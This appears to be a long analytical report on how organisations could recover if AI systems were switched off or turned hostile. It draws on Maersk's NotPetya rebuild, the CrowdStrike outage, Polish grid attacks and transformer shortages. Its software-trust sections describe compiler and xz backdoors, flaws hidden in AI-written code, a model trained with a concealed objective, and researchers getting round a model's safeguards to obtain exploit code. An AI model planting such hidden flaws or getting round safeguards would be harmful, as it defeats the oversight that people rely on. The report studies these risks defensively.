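Maersk, a Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's trade, had to rebuild nearly all its computer systems in 2017. On 22 June, a server in its Ukrainian office downloaded a tax program update that attackers had used to plant NotPetya, malicious software that scrambled the contents of Windows computers and displayed a fake ransom demand. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), NotPetya became active on 27 June, spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's computers worldwide within about an hour.

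Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that he decided to shut down the network, which took six to eight hours. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Maersk may have needed less new hardware than "replaced" implies. Banks describes staff installing a clean version of Windows from USB sticks, which suggests that many of the computers were old ones with new software. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that the company also quickly built 2,000 laptops, many of them bought from high-street shops. The shops could not supply enough USB sticks, so Banks had to send the installation files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy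 Deloitte to their local offices, where people copied them onto sticks.

The clean computers were of limited use until Maersk restored Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls who can log in and what they can open. Maersk had copies of the directory in many places, but they were all online, and NotPetya destroyed almost every one in a common-cause failure. One copy survived in Lagos (some accounts say Ghana) because a power cut had taken its server offline. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect the administrator and the drive. Banks thinks this saved as much as four weeks. Maersk's other data was safer because NotPetya had not infected the storage systems, but the index to the backups was on an infected server.

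Banks had about 2,000 technology staff of his own and recalls another 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* mentions a team of just over 130, so either IBM sent nearly all of the 10,000 or the two figures count different things. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to set up computers, and borrowed cloud engineers from companies the attack had missed.

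| Time since the attack | Progress |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Maersk has the surviving directory copy and a design for a clean Windows installation |
| 9 days | The directory is working again and 2,000 laptops are ready |
| 2 weeks | All global applications are back |
| 4 weeks | All laptops are ready |
| 5 weeks | The whole technology estate is rebuilt, by Deloitte's account |
| 3 months | The business is fully back online, by Banks's later account |

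The first four rows come from a 2019 talk by Banks, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had earlier described a faster recovery. In ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, he says the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. This is hard to reconcile with a timeline in which 2,000 laptops were ready after nine days. Snabe added that such a rebuild would normally take at least six months, and that Maersk's volume fell by only 20 per cent while it had essentially no IT, as Supply Chain Dive reported.

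A shortage of technicians does not seem to explain why the laptops took four weeks. If each installation takes an hour, 2,000 people working ten hours a day could finish 49,000 of them in under three days. Maersk first had to design the installation, restore the directory and get the files to offices in 130 countries. A joint British, Dutch and Indian team also had to check the security of every new server, and Deloitte says it checked more than 1,200 in ten days. At that rate, 3,500 servers would take about 29 days.

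Maersk's recovery is good evidence that a large firm can rebuild from almost nothing in weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a switch-off that affects everyone, because Maersk relied on other companies' staff, networks and shops. Banks says the attack hit about 7,000 companies. Most of the world's technicians were still free to help.

### CrowdStrike and the need to touch each machine

The outage of July 2024 affected far more computers and was accidental. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, frequently updates the protective software on its customers' computers. On 19 July it sent an update with 21 fields of data to software that expected 20, which made Windows crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

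CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many that had received it crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Some recovered after a restart on a wired connection. For the rest, somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file, and if the disk was encrypted they also needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, three days after withdrawing the file.

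CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports a fast recovery, with more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors (the copies of its software on customers' machines) online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These are percentages of all sensors online before the update, including those on computers that never crashed. If one computer in five had crashed, for example, 3 per cent still offline would mean that 15 per cent of the crashed machines were still down after five days.

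Independent measurements from American hospitals also show that most services returned quickly and a few took much longer. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital systems over the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Within six hours, 58.1 per cent of hospital services had recovered, but 7.8 per cent were down for more than 48 hours. The scans could not show what was happening inside a hospital, so a service that was back online might still have been hard to use.

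Delta Air Lines was one of the slower companies to recover. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and its chief executive put the cost at half a billion dollars in five days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Once the servers had restarted, their applications still had to synchronise with one another. Delta said that it had plenty of crew, but that the system for getting them to the right flights was taking the longest to recover.

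The CrowdStrike outage is the best argument against expecting hardware repairs to take months. If each of the 8.5 million devices needed 15 minutes of work, which is only a guess, about 21,000 people working ten hours a day could repair them all in ten days. The affected companies employed many more technicians than that. But the repair was unusually easy because CrowdStrike knew the cause almost at once, nobody had destroyed any data, and customers could trust a computer again as soon as the bad file was gone. Deleting one file would not make a machine trustworthy again after a hostile AI or an attacker had been inside it.

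### Damaged controllers in Poland

Controllers for physical equipment can be harder to repair than office computers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's cyber incident team, describes an attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snow. At most of the farms, the attackers used a default account to log in to the units that relay readings and commands between the substation and the grid operator. They installed a corrupted version of the units' built-in software, with an instruction that the processor could not carry out, so the units restarted repeatedly. On another make of controller, they deleted the files. They gave other devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses, which would delay anyone trying to repair them.

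The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska calculates that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. But Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told SecurityWeek that some devices were so damaged that "there was no way to restore them in the field". Substations of this kind normally have no staff on site, so somebody has to drive to each one with a replacement.

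The same attackers reached a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they stopped its controllers and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The attackers had come in through another controller. They damaged it as they left, and it never started again, even after a factory reset.

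The operators recovered successfully because they had usable backups and controllers that accepted them. But they began the recovery at about 7:30 in the morning, and the attackers remained in the network until after ten. The plant's staff had at first blamed a contractor. Their quick reset also erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. A more careful investigation would lengthen the recovery, and a plant with a short survival time may have to restart equipment before anyone knows whether it can be trusted.

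After the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised American operators to plan for inoperative devices to avoid prolonged outages, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. A firm can do this by keeping spares, but how many it needs depends on how many other firms will want the same model in the same week.

### What happens when everyone needs the same technicians

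The time needed for hands-on repairs is easy to estimate:

repair time = machines × hours per machine / (technicians × hours worked per day)

Suppose a firm has 50,000 machines that each need an hour of a technician's time. If 600 technicians work ten hours a day, they supply 6,000 hours of work daily and finish in 8.3 days. If an AI switch-off leaves twenty such firms relying on the same 600 technicians, the total rises to a million hours and takes 167 days, even though each firm's machines need the same amount of work as before.

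The order of work affects how many firms would be ready within 30 days. If the technicians finish one firm before starting the next, the third firm is ready after 25 days and the fourth after 33, so only three would meet the deadline. If the technicians divide their time equally among the firms, none would. It might be better to start with the most important tenth of the machines at every firm, which would take about 17 days to rebuild. All twenty firms could then offer some service in time, if they knew in advance which machines were most important.

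The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes nobody else can help. The CrowdStrike outage affected thousands of organisations at once, but most of them had their own technicians. Maersk's sales staff learned to set up laptops. If each of the twenty firms could find 600 people to do this, they would all again finish in 8.3 days. It is much harder to train a salesperson to restore a company's directory or reprogram a turbine controller, so a shortage of specialists is more likely than a shortage of general labour.

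The example may also be too optimistic, because it leaves out the preparation needed before large-scale repairs can begin. Maersk needed nine days to get its directory working. Adding nine days would roughly double a single firm's recovery time, to about 17 days. It would make little difference to the 167 days for twenty firms, as long as each firm had its own specialists and they could all prepare at the same time.

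### Spare parts

Parts cause a similar problem when a supplier can deliver only a fixed number a day. Suppose that each of the twenty firms needs 300 new controllers. They share a store of 300 spares, and the supplier can deliver 20 a day to all of them together. The last controller arrives after

(firms affected × 300 − 300) / 20 days.

The table compares this with the wait for technicians. All the numbers are again illustrative.

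| Firms affected | Days to rebuild all the computers | Days until the last controller arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 42 | 60 |
| 20 | 167 | 285 |

Without the shared store, one firm would wait 15 days and twenty firms would wait 300. The store would eliminate the wait if one firm were hit, but would shorten it by only 5 per cent if twenty were. Extra technicians would not shorten the wait, because they would have nothing to install.

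Suppliers can sometimes increase production, and engineers can take parts from less important sites. How much this helps depends on the part. Shops stock laptops, but large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations, transmission lines and cities, are much harder to replace. Many utilities keep spares, and some share them, but once these run out, utilities have to order more and wait. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, the average wait in the United States in the second quarter of 2025 was 128 weeks (nearly two and a half years) for a power transformer, 143 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear, which includes circuit breakers.

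More recent reports suggest that supply is still tight. In May, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. In September, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reported two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through the transformer's casing. A transformer factory can therefore lack parts as well as production capacity.

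Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect the shortage to get worse. Supplies of transformers and other critical equipment could fall well behind American demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030, according to *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that a trade disruption would push the transformer shortfall to 25 per cent, and that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap between supply and demand. Yury Dvorkin, who led the research, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for speed. The growth of AI is therefore helping to use up the equipment that a grid would need to recover from losing AI.

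These waits would matter only if a switch-off or an attack destroyed transformers. NotPetya, the CrowdStrike update and the Polish attack destroyed none, and turning off an AI system would not normally destroy any. The electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considered might destroy them, and so might an AI dispatcher that deliberately overloaded them, if it could also defeat their protective devices.

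The waiting times are also for ordinary orders, which spend much of that time in a queue. In an emergency, a government could move a damaged substation to the front, and the wait might be much shorter than 128 weeks. That would work for a few substations, but if hundreds needed transformers, most would still wait behind equally urgent orders. A lasting switch-off of AI would at least remove data centres from the queue, and engineers might be able to reuse some of their transformers where the voltages matched.

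### Why shared reserves are too small

Sharing reserves is usually sensible. Suppose each of the twenty firms has a 1 per cent chance a year of needing the 300 spare controllers, and their failures are independent. Two or more firms would then need the store in only about 1.7 per cent of years. A manager would struggle to justify the cost of buying twenty times as many spares.

Mutual-aid schemes rely on a similar assumption about people. Electricity companies lend one another repair crews after storms, which works because a storm damages some regions and spares others. Maersk's borrowed cloud engineers came from companies with no emergency of their own. If many companies lost the same AI supplier, or could no longer trust the same controllers, on the same day, each would have a good reason to keep its crews at home, and the scheme would have almost nobody to lend.

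Firms can also pay a supplier for priority in an emergency, but if all twenty have paid, none of them moves ahead of the others. Some repairs would have to wait for each other too, because telephone exchanges need electricity and the crews restoring electricity need telephones.

A shared reserve would have to be large enough to supply all the members that could fail at the same time. Members cannot work out how many that is from their own inventories, because they also need to know which AI suppliers, controller models and repair contractors the others use. Competitors may be reluctant to share this information, and a complete list would be very useful to an attacker.

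## Could the software used for recovery be trusted?

When staff restore a computer from a backup, they assume that the backup is clean. They also assume that the program that copies it, the operating system and the firmware (the built-in software that runs first when a computer starts) are clean. An attacker who controls the firmware may be able to change whatever staff install on top of it.

These assumptions are usually safe. If a company withdraws an AI model because it gives bad advice, nobody has much reason to suspect last week's backup. The assumptions become doubtful when an AI or an attacker has had the chance to alter other software, particularly if nobody knows when the alterations began. If a firm keeps each daily backup for 90 days and discovers an intrusion that started 120 days ago, every backup it holds was made after the intrusion began. Maersk's surviving directory copy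 was useful because NotPetya had never reached it, and because NotPetya had damaged the other copies so obviously that nobody would have tried to use them. A hidden alteration, by contrast, is copied into each new backup, which still works normally.

### Thompson's argument

Rebuilding everything from source code, the text that programmers write and can read, may not solve the problem. A program called a compiler translates source code into an executable, the long series of numbers that the computer runs. Reviewers prefer to read source code because executables are hard to understand.

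In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explains why reading the source code is not enough to show that software can be trusted. He starts with the fact that a program can print a complete copy of its own source code, along with anything else its author wants to include.

He then shows that a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use each version to compile the next. To add a new symbol to the compiler, a programmer writes the symbol's numerical value into the source code and compiles the code once. The programmer can then delete the number from the source code, because the new compiler contains it and will pass it on to later versions.

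A malicious programmer could pass on a flaw in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known only to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made the compiler also detect when it was compiling a new compiler and insert both alterations. He could then remove every trace from the source code, and the flaw would still reappear each time somebody rebuilt the compiler.

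Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." If a firm used a compromised compiler to rebuild all its software, it could put the attacker's flaw back into every program, even if it had carefully reviewed the source code. Thompson thought such flaws would be even harder to find at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor.

Thompson showed that the attack was possible, but not how often anyone would manage it. According to thaliaarchi's notes in *Trusting Trust*, he confirmed that he had tried it internally, and somebody noticed because the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. The hidden code has to keep recognising programs that other people are changing. If it fails to recognise the compiler even once, the next version of the compiler won't contain it. An attacker can make this less likely by giving the code several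 ways to recognise its targets.

### Checking one compiler with another

Any tool used to check a compiler might itself be compromised. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a three-step way around this problem that uses a second compiler of separate origin.

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, the version that supposedly produced it.
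2. Use the result to compile the suspect compiler's own source code.
3. Compare the outcome, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The first step produces an executable that looks different from the real parent, because two compilers rarely translate a program the same way. But it should behave the same, just as two makes of calculator both give 4 for 2 + 2. In the second step it should therefore produce exactly the executable an honest parent would have. If the suspect compiler contains something that its source code does not, the two files will differ.

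Wheeler proved that a match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, as long as certain assumptions hold. The second compiler must interpret the programming language the same way and contain nothing hidden that would affect this one task. The parent must also always give the same output for the same input. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection. The second compiler can be slow and lack most features, so people could write a simple one and check it thoroughly.

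Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, and it exposed the one that contained a deliberate corruption. The largest of the four was GCC, a widely used compiler for the C language, which he checked using Intel's compiler. At first the files did not match, for two harmless reasons. GCC had recorded a folder name in the finished program, and its build process had reused an old component that, according to the documentation, it would rebuild. Wheeler found tracking down the second cause "extremely time-consuming". Staff who got a mismatch during a real recovery would not know whether they had found an attack or a harmless difference, and their stocks would be running down while they investigated.

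### Reproducible builds and offline copies

Most of the software that a firm has to restore is ordinary programs, usually supplied as executables that someone else compiled. Reproducible builds make it possible to check these executables. *Lila* (2026) defines the practice as ensuring that the same source code, in a defined software environment, produces an identical executable on any machine and at any time. Independent organisations can then rebuild a program and compare their results with the supplier's. If someone has tampered with the supplier's build machine, its executable will differ from everyone else's.

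Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as recording the time of compilation. Developers have to remove these variations before a comparison is useful, so this work should be done in the years before a crisis. Volunteers have been doing it for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and *Reproducible Builds* (2021) reports that it is associated with better quality control.

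An offline copy is simpler. Someone saves the software to a drive and disconnects it, or writes it to a disc that nobody can alter. Wheeler recommends such media for checking a whole system, and advises using a separate, isolated machine, because a compromised computer could change files while copying them or show reviewers false source code.

| Method | What success shows | What could still be wrong |
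|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | The compiler matches its source code | The source code is malicious, or both compilers hide the same alteration |
| Reproducible builds | The supplier's executable is what others get from the same source code | The source code is malicious, or everyone used the same corrupted compiler |
| Offline copy | Nobody has changed the software since its disconnection | The software was already compromised that day |

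Together, the methods cover most of one another's gaps. A firm could check its compiler, rebuild its programs with it and lock the results in a cupboard, but it would still depend on somebody having read and understood the source code.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024, two official releases of xz, a file-compression package for Linux systems, contained malicious code. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that the code could compromise remote logins and was in version 5.6.0, from late February, and version 5.6.1, from 9 March. Most of it was in the project's public source code repository, disguised as two compressed test files. Another part was only in the packaged release files, so people who reviewed the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

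The code seems to have come from someone the project trusted. Andres Freund, the engineer who discovered it, judged that the contributor responsible was either directly involved or the victim of a severe compromise. He thought a compromise was less likely because the contributor had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the xz backdoor. Organisations that rebuilt xz from the release files would all have got the same backdoor, and their matching results would have falsely reassured them. Comparing the release files with the public source repository would have shown a difference, but someone would have had to make that comparison and ask why the files differed.

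Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then traced the fault to the original project. He published his findings on 29 March, about a month after the first bad release. This supports the case for open software, since an outsider with no special access could investigate. But he had a symptom to follow, and a backdoor that slowed nothing down might have lasted much longer. The number of backdoors that have escaped notice is unknown.

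The discussion that followed also shows how hard it can be to choose a safe version to restore. One participant asked whether people should go back to a release before 5.6.0. Liguori (2024) replied that he would not trust older files from the project's website either, because the attacker could have altered them and clearly had the signing key, which produces the digital signatures that users check to confirm a file is genuine. Someone who had saved an older release offline would have been better off than someone downloading the same release that day.

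Most of the affected Linux distributions were very new or updated continuously, according to Linux Compatible. Users of distributions that update more slowly were mostly unaffected because they had not yet installed the new version of xz. Deliberately updating some systems late is therefore a reasonable defence against an attack that people discover within weeks, though it also delays security fixes.

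### When AI writes the code

All these checks eventually depend on people who can read source code and judge it, and AI can produce far more code than they can read. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds, from the amended filing, that average daily code output per engineer from July to September was over 45 times the 2024 level. If reviewing a colleague's daily output took half an hour in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take more than 22 hours.

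Anthropic's figures show how quickly human review can become impractical, but they do not describe the software in a typical waterworks. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has probably gone further than most companies. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. After a switch-off, the people left in charge of a program written this way might know its purpose but not how it worked.

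AI also has access that an attacker would otherwise need to obtain. Wheeler thought that one knowledgeable person could write Thompson's kind of attack, and that getting permission to change an important compiler was usually harder. Coding agents need permission to change software to do their jobs. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August, under monitoring. This doesn't mean that any of them has hidden anything, but if people came to suspect one, they would have a great deal of code to check.

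The Bun project shows what the checking might involve. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In a post for Bun (2026), its founder, Jarred Sumner, recalls writing the first version by himself in a year, before AI tools could help. In 2026 he used 64 copies of Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. This took 11 days, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year.

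The result was about a million lines long. Anthropic (2026) says that it passed all of Bun's existing tests before the team adopted it, and that the team has fixed 19 faults that appeared afterwards. Willison (2026) says that by July it was running on millions of devices as part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, rejects the idea that tests can show that a million lines of code no person has reviewed are reliable. He points out that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs that Sumner gave as his reason for the rewrite. Andrew Kelley created Zig, the language Bun was leaving, and had fallen out with the project, so he is hardly neutral, but his objection is a good one. The tests were not the only check, however. Other copies of Claude reviewed every change. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a report on a Russian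 Linux site, says that the team also ran 11 rounds of security checks and began continuous fuzzing, which means repeatedly giving a program unusual input to see whether it fails. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors, although about 4 per cent of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where it checks less.

Those checks are much better at finding accidental faults than deliberately hidden ones. A program might misbehave only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a million random tests would have roughly one chance in 18 trillion of hitting the right one. Somebody reading the code might find the fault, but at 200 lines an hour, which is only a guess, a million lines would take 5,000 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would need more than 60 working days, well beyond the 30-day recovery in the earlier examples.

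Maintaining the code without AI might be easier than vetting all of it, because engineers can start by learning the parts that need attention. Bun's translation also follows the structure of the original, so an engineer who remembers the Zig version should be able to find the matching part of the Rust one. In another Anthropic project, Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents over a weekend to turn a program into 165,000 lines of a different language, but with a new design, so engineers could not use the original's structure to find their way around the code. Based on these projects, Anthropic advises correcting the process that generates the code instead of the code itself. After a switch-off that process would no longer exist, and engineers would have to correct the code by hand.

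### Going back to a version from before AI

Restoring older software that people wrote and understood would avoid much of this. Bun's last stable Zig release, version 1.3.14, is still available, but returning to it would bring back the 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes. Even that release may not predate AI contributions, since Kelley mentions that a bot called RoboBun became the project's leading contributor. A firm that wanted a version written entirely by people might have to go back further and give up more.

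Old software also becomes incompatible with newer systems. When Wheeler was choosing a version of GCC to test, the GCC 4.3 on his computer could not compile the source code of the older GCC 3.1.1. The version he chose, 3.0.4, used a form of a standard command that newer systems no longer accepted by default. He solved that with one setting, but he was an expert with time to experiment.

Data can be a greater obstacle. A hospital might save a copy of its prescribing program in 2024, let AI rewrite the program several times, and turn the AI off in 2032. The old copy would have no entries for drugs approved since 2024, and it might not be able to read eight years of records in a newer format. Staff could write a program to convert the records, but patients' safety would then depend on new software written in a hurry without AI. The old copy might also lack the software to work with newer printers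 and pumps. The hospital could avoid some of these problems by keeping a few old machines or running the program on a simulated one.

A smaller program may be a better fallback than an old one. Wheeler describes how the developer of tcc, a small C compiler, showed that it could start up with little other software and then compile the Linux operating system's core from source code. People could review a system like that far more easily than a modern one. A service that needs only 60 per cent of its normal output might manage with a program that does the essential work and is short enough for a few engineers to read in full. Somebody would have to write it before the switch-off and update it as the data changes.

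### Finding hidden behaviour

Researchers have had some success at finding hidden behaviour in AI models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. An AI developer could therefore hope to investigate its own model, but a hospital that rents access to one would have only the access the fourth team had. Finding one planted objective also doesn't show that a method would find every other kind, or that a model has no hidden objective when a search finds nothing.

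Automated code review is useful but far from complete. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI review could have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Those bugs were presumably accidental, and a deliberately disguised flaw should be harder to find. But Wheeler discusses contests in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent, and thinks simple measures would defeat many of the entries. Automatically reformatting the code exposes some tricks, and stricter programming languages rule out others.

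### Backups that share a cause

A firm that cannot be sure of any one copy will want several. The earlier example of a hospital with two fallbacks covered only the extremes, in which failures were either independent or always shared. Real backups will usually fall between the two.

Let p be the chance that each backup fails, and let b be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to both. The shared cause disables both backups with probability b × p. Each can also fail for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − b) × p. The chance of losing both is therefore approximately

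b × p + ((1 − b) × p)².

With p at 10 per cent and half the failures shared, this is 0.05 + 0.05², or 5.25 per cent. The hospital would lose a single backup 10 per cent of the time, so the second still helps, but the risk of losing both is about five times what it would be if the failures were independent. The table extends the calculation to a third backup, assuming that the shared cause disables all three.

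| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing both of two backups | Chance of losing all of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

For recovery software, the common cause could be a corrupted compiler, a compromised package like xz, a stolen signing key or the AI that wrote both backups. Having different authors helps, but it does not guarantee that the backups will fail independently. Wheeler cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too, perhaps because some parts of a task are hard for everyone.

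Two copies of Claude checked each change to Bun in separate sessions, but the same model had written the code. If each copy missed a tenth of the flaws, and half of those were flaws that any copy would miss, about 5.3 per cent of flaws would get past both. Adding a third copy would lower that only to 5.0 per cent. Replacing one of the two copies with a different reviewer that missed just as many flaws, only a tenth of which Claude was also bound to miss, would lower it to 1.8 per cent.

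## What has happened when users had to give up an AI system?

Companies and governments have taken AI systems away from people who were using them, usually because of a legal or commercial dispute. These withdrawals test parts of the switch-off claim, since somebody had to order them and the users had to find another way to work. Nobody has yet had to rebuild a service after a hostile AI corrupted its software.

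| System | Who ended access | For how long | What users could turn to | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority | About four weeks | Other tools, or ChatGPT through a foreign connection | Yes |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | A few days | GPT-5 | Yes, for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | Permanently | Newer OpenAI models | No |
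| Claude in the US military, 2026 | The president and the defence secretary | Still in force, after a phase-out of about seven months | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, under a Commerce Department order | 19 days | Older Claude models, or a competitor's | Yes |

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both were built on the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm that Friday, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

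The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

This is good evidence that a cooperative company can quickly stop a model it runs itself, even one it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But it doesn't show much about whether users can fall back on manual operation, because Fable had been available for only three days and every other Claude model kept working. Most customers could go back to whatever they had been using on Monday, and no employer had had time to dismiss staff or redesign its work around the new model.

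The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and reports that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but if it is correct, a government that really considered the behaviour too dangerous would have had to withdraw the substitutes as well. Users kept their fallback partly because the order covered only one company's models.

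The government let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

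Some customers may have left before the models returned. In July, after the return, Willison (2026) judged that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. By then the uncertainty was mostly about how much access a subscription would include.

### Seven months to take Claude out of the Pentagon

The US military had been using Claude for some time, and removing it was slow. In a dispute that began over contract terms, Anthropic wanted to rule out the mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Competing models were then available only on the military's unclassified systems. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

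On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

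Organisations with simpler arrangements moved first. Within about a week, ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence.

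Units in combat found it harder to give up Claude. Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) reports that American forces kept using it in the Iran war after the order. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes no estimate of when the move would finish.

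Scientific American gives several reasons for the delay. Technicians had to remove Claude from each connected system separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could handle classified data. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Every model also makes characteristic mistakes, so people who had learned to spot Claude's had to learn another model's. An organisation could do some of this work in advance by getting a second model approved.

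*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, as saying that the Pentagon's move off Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete by 10 September. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was in too many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report. The summary puts the delay at about two months, although 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August.

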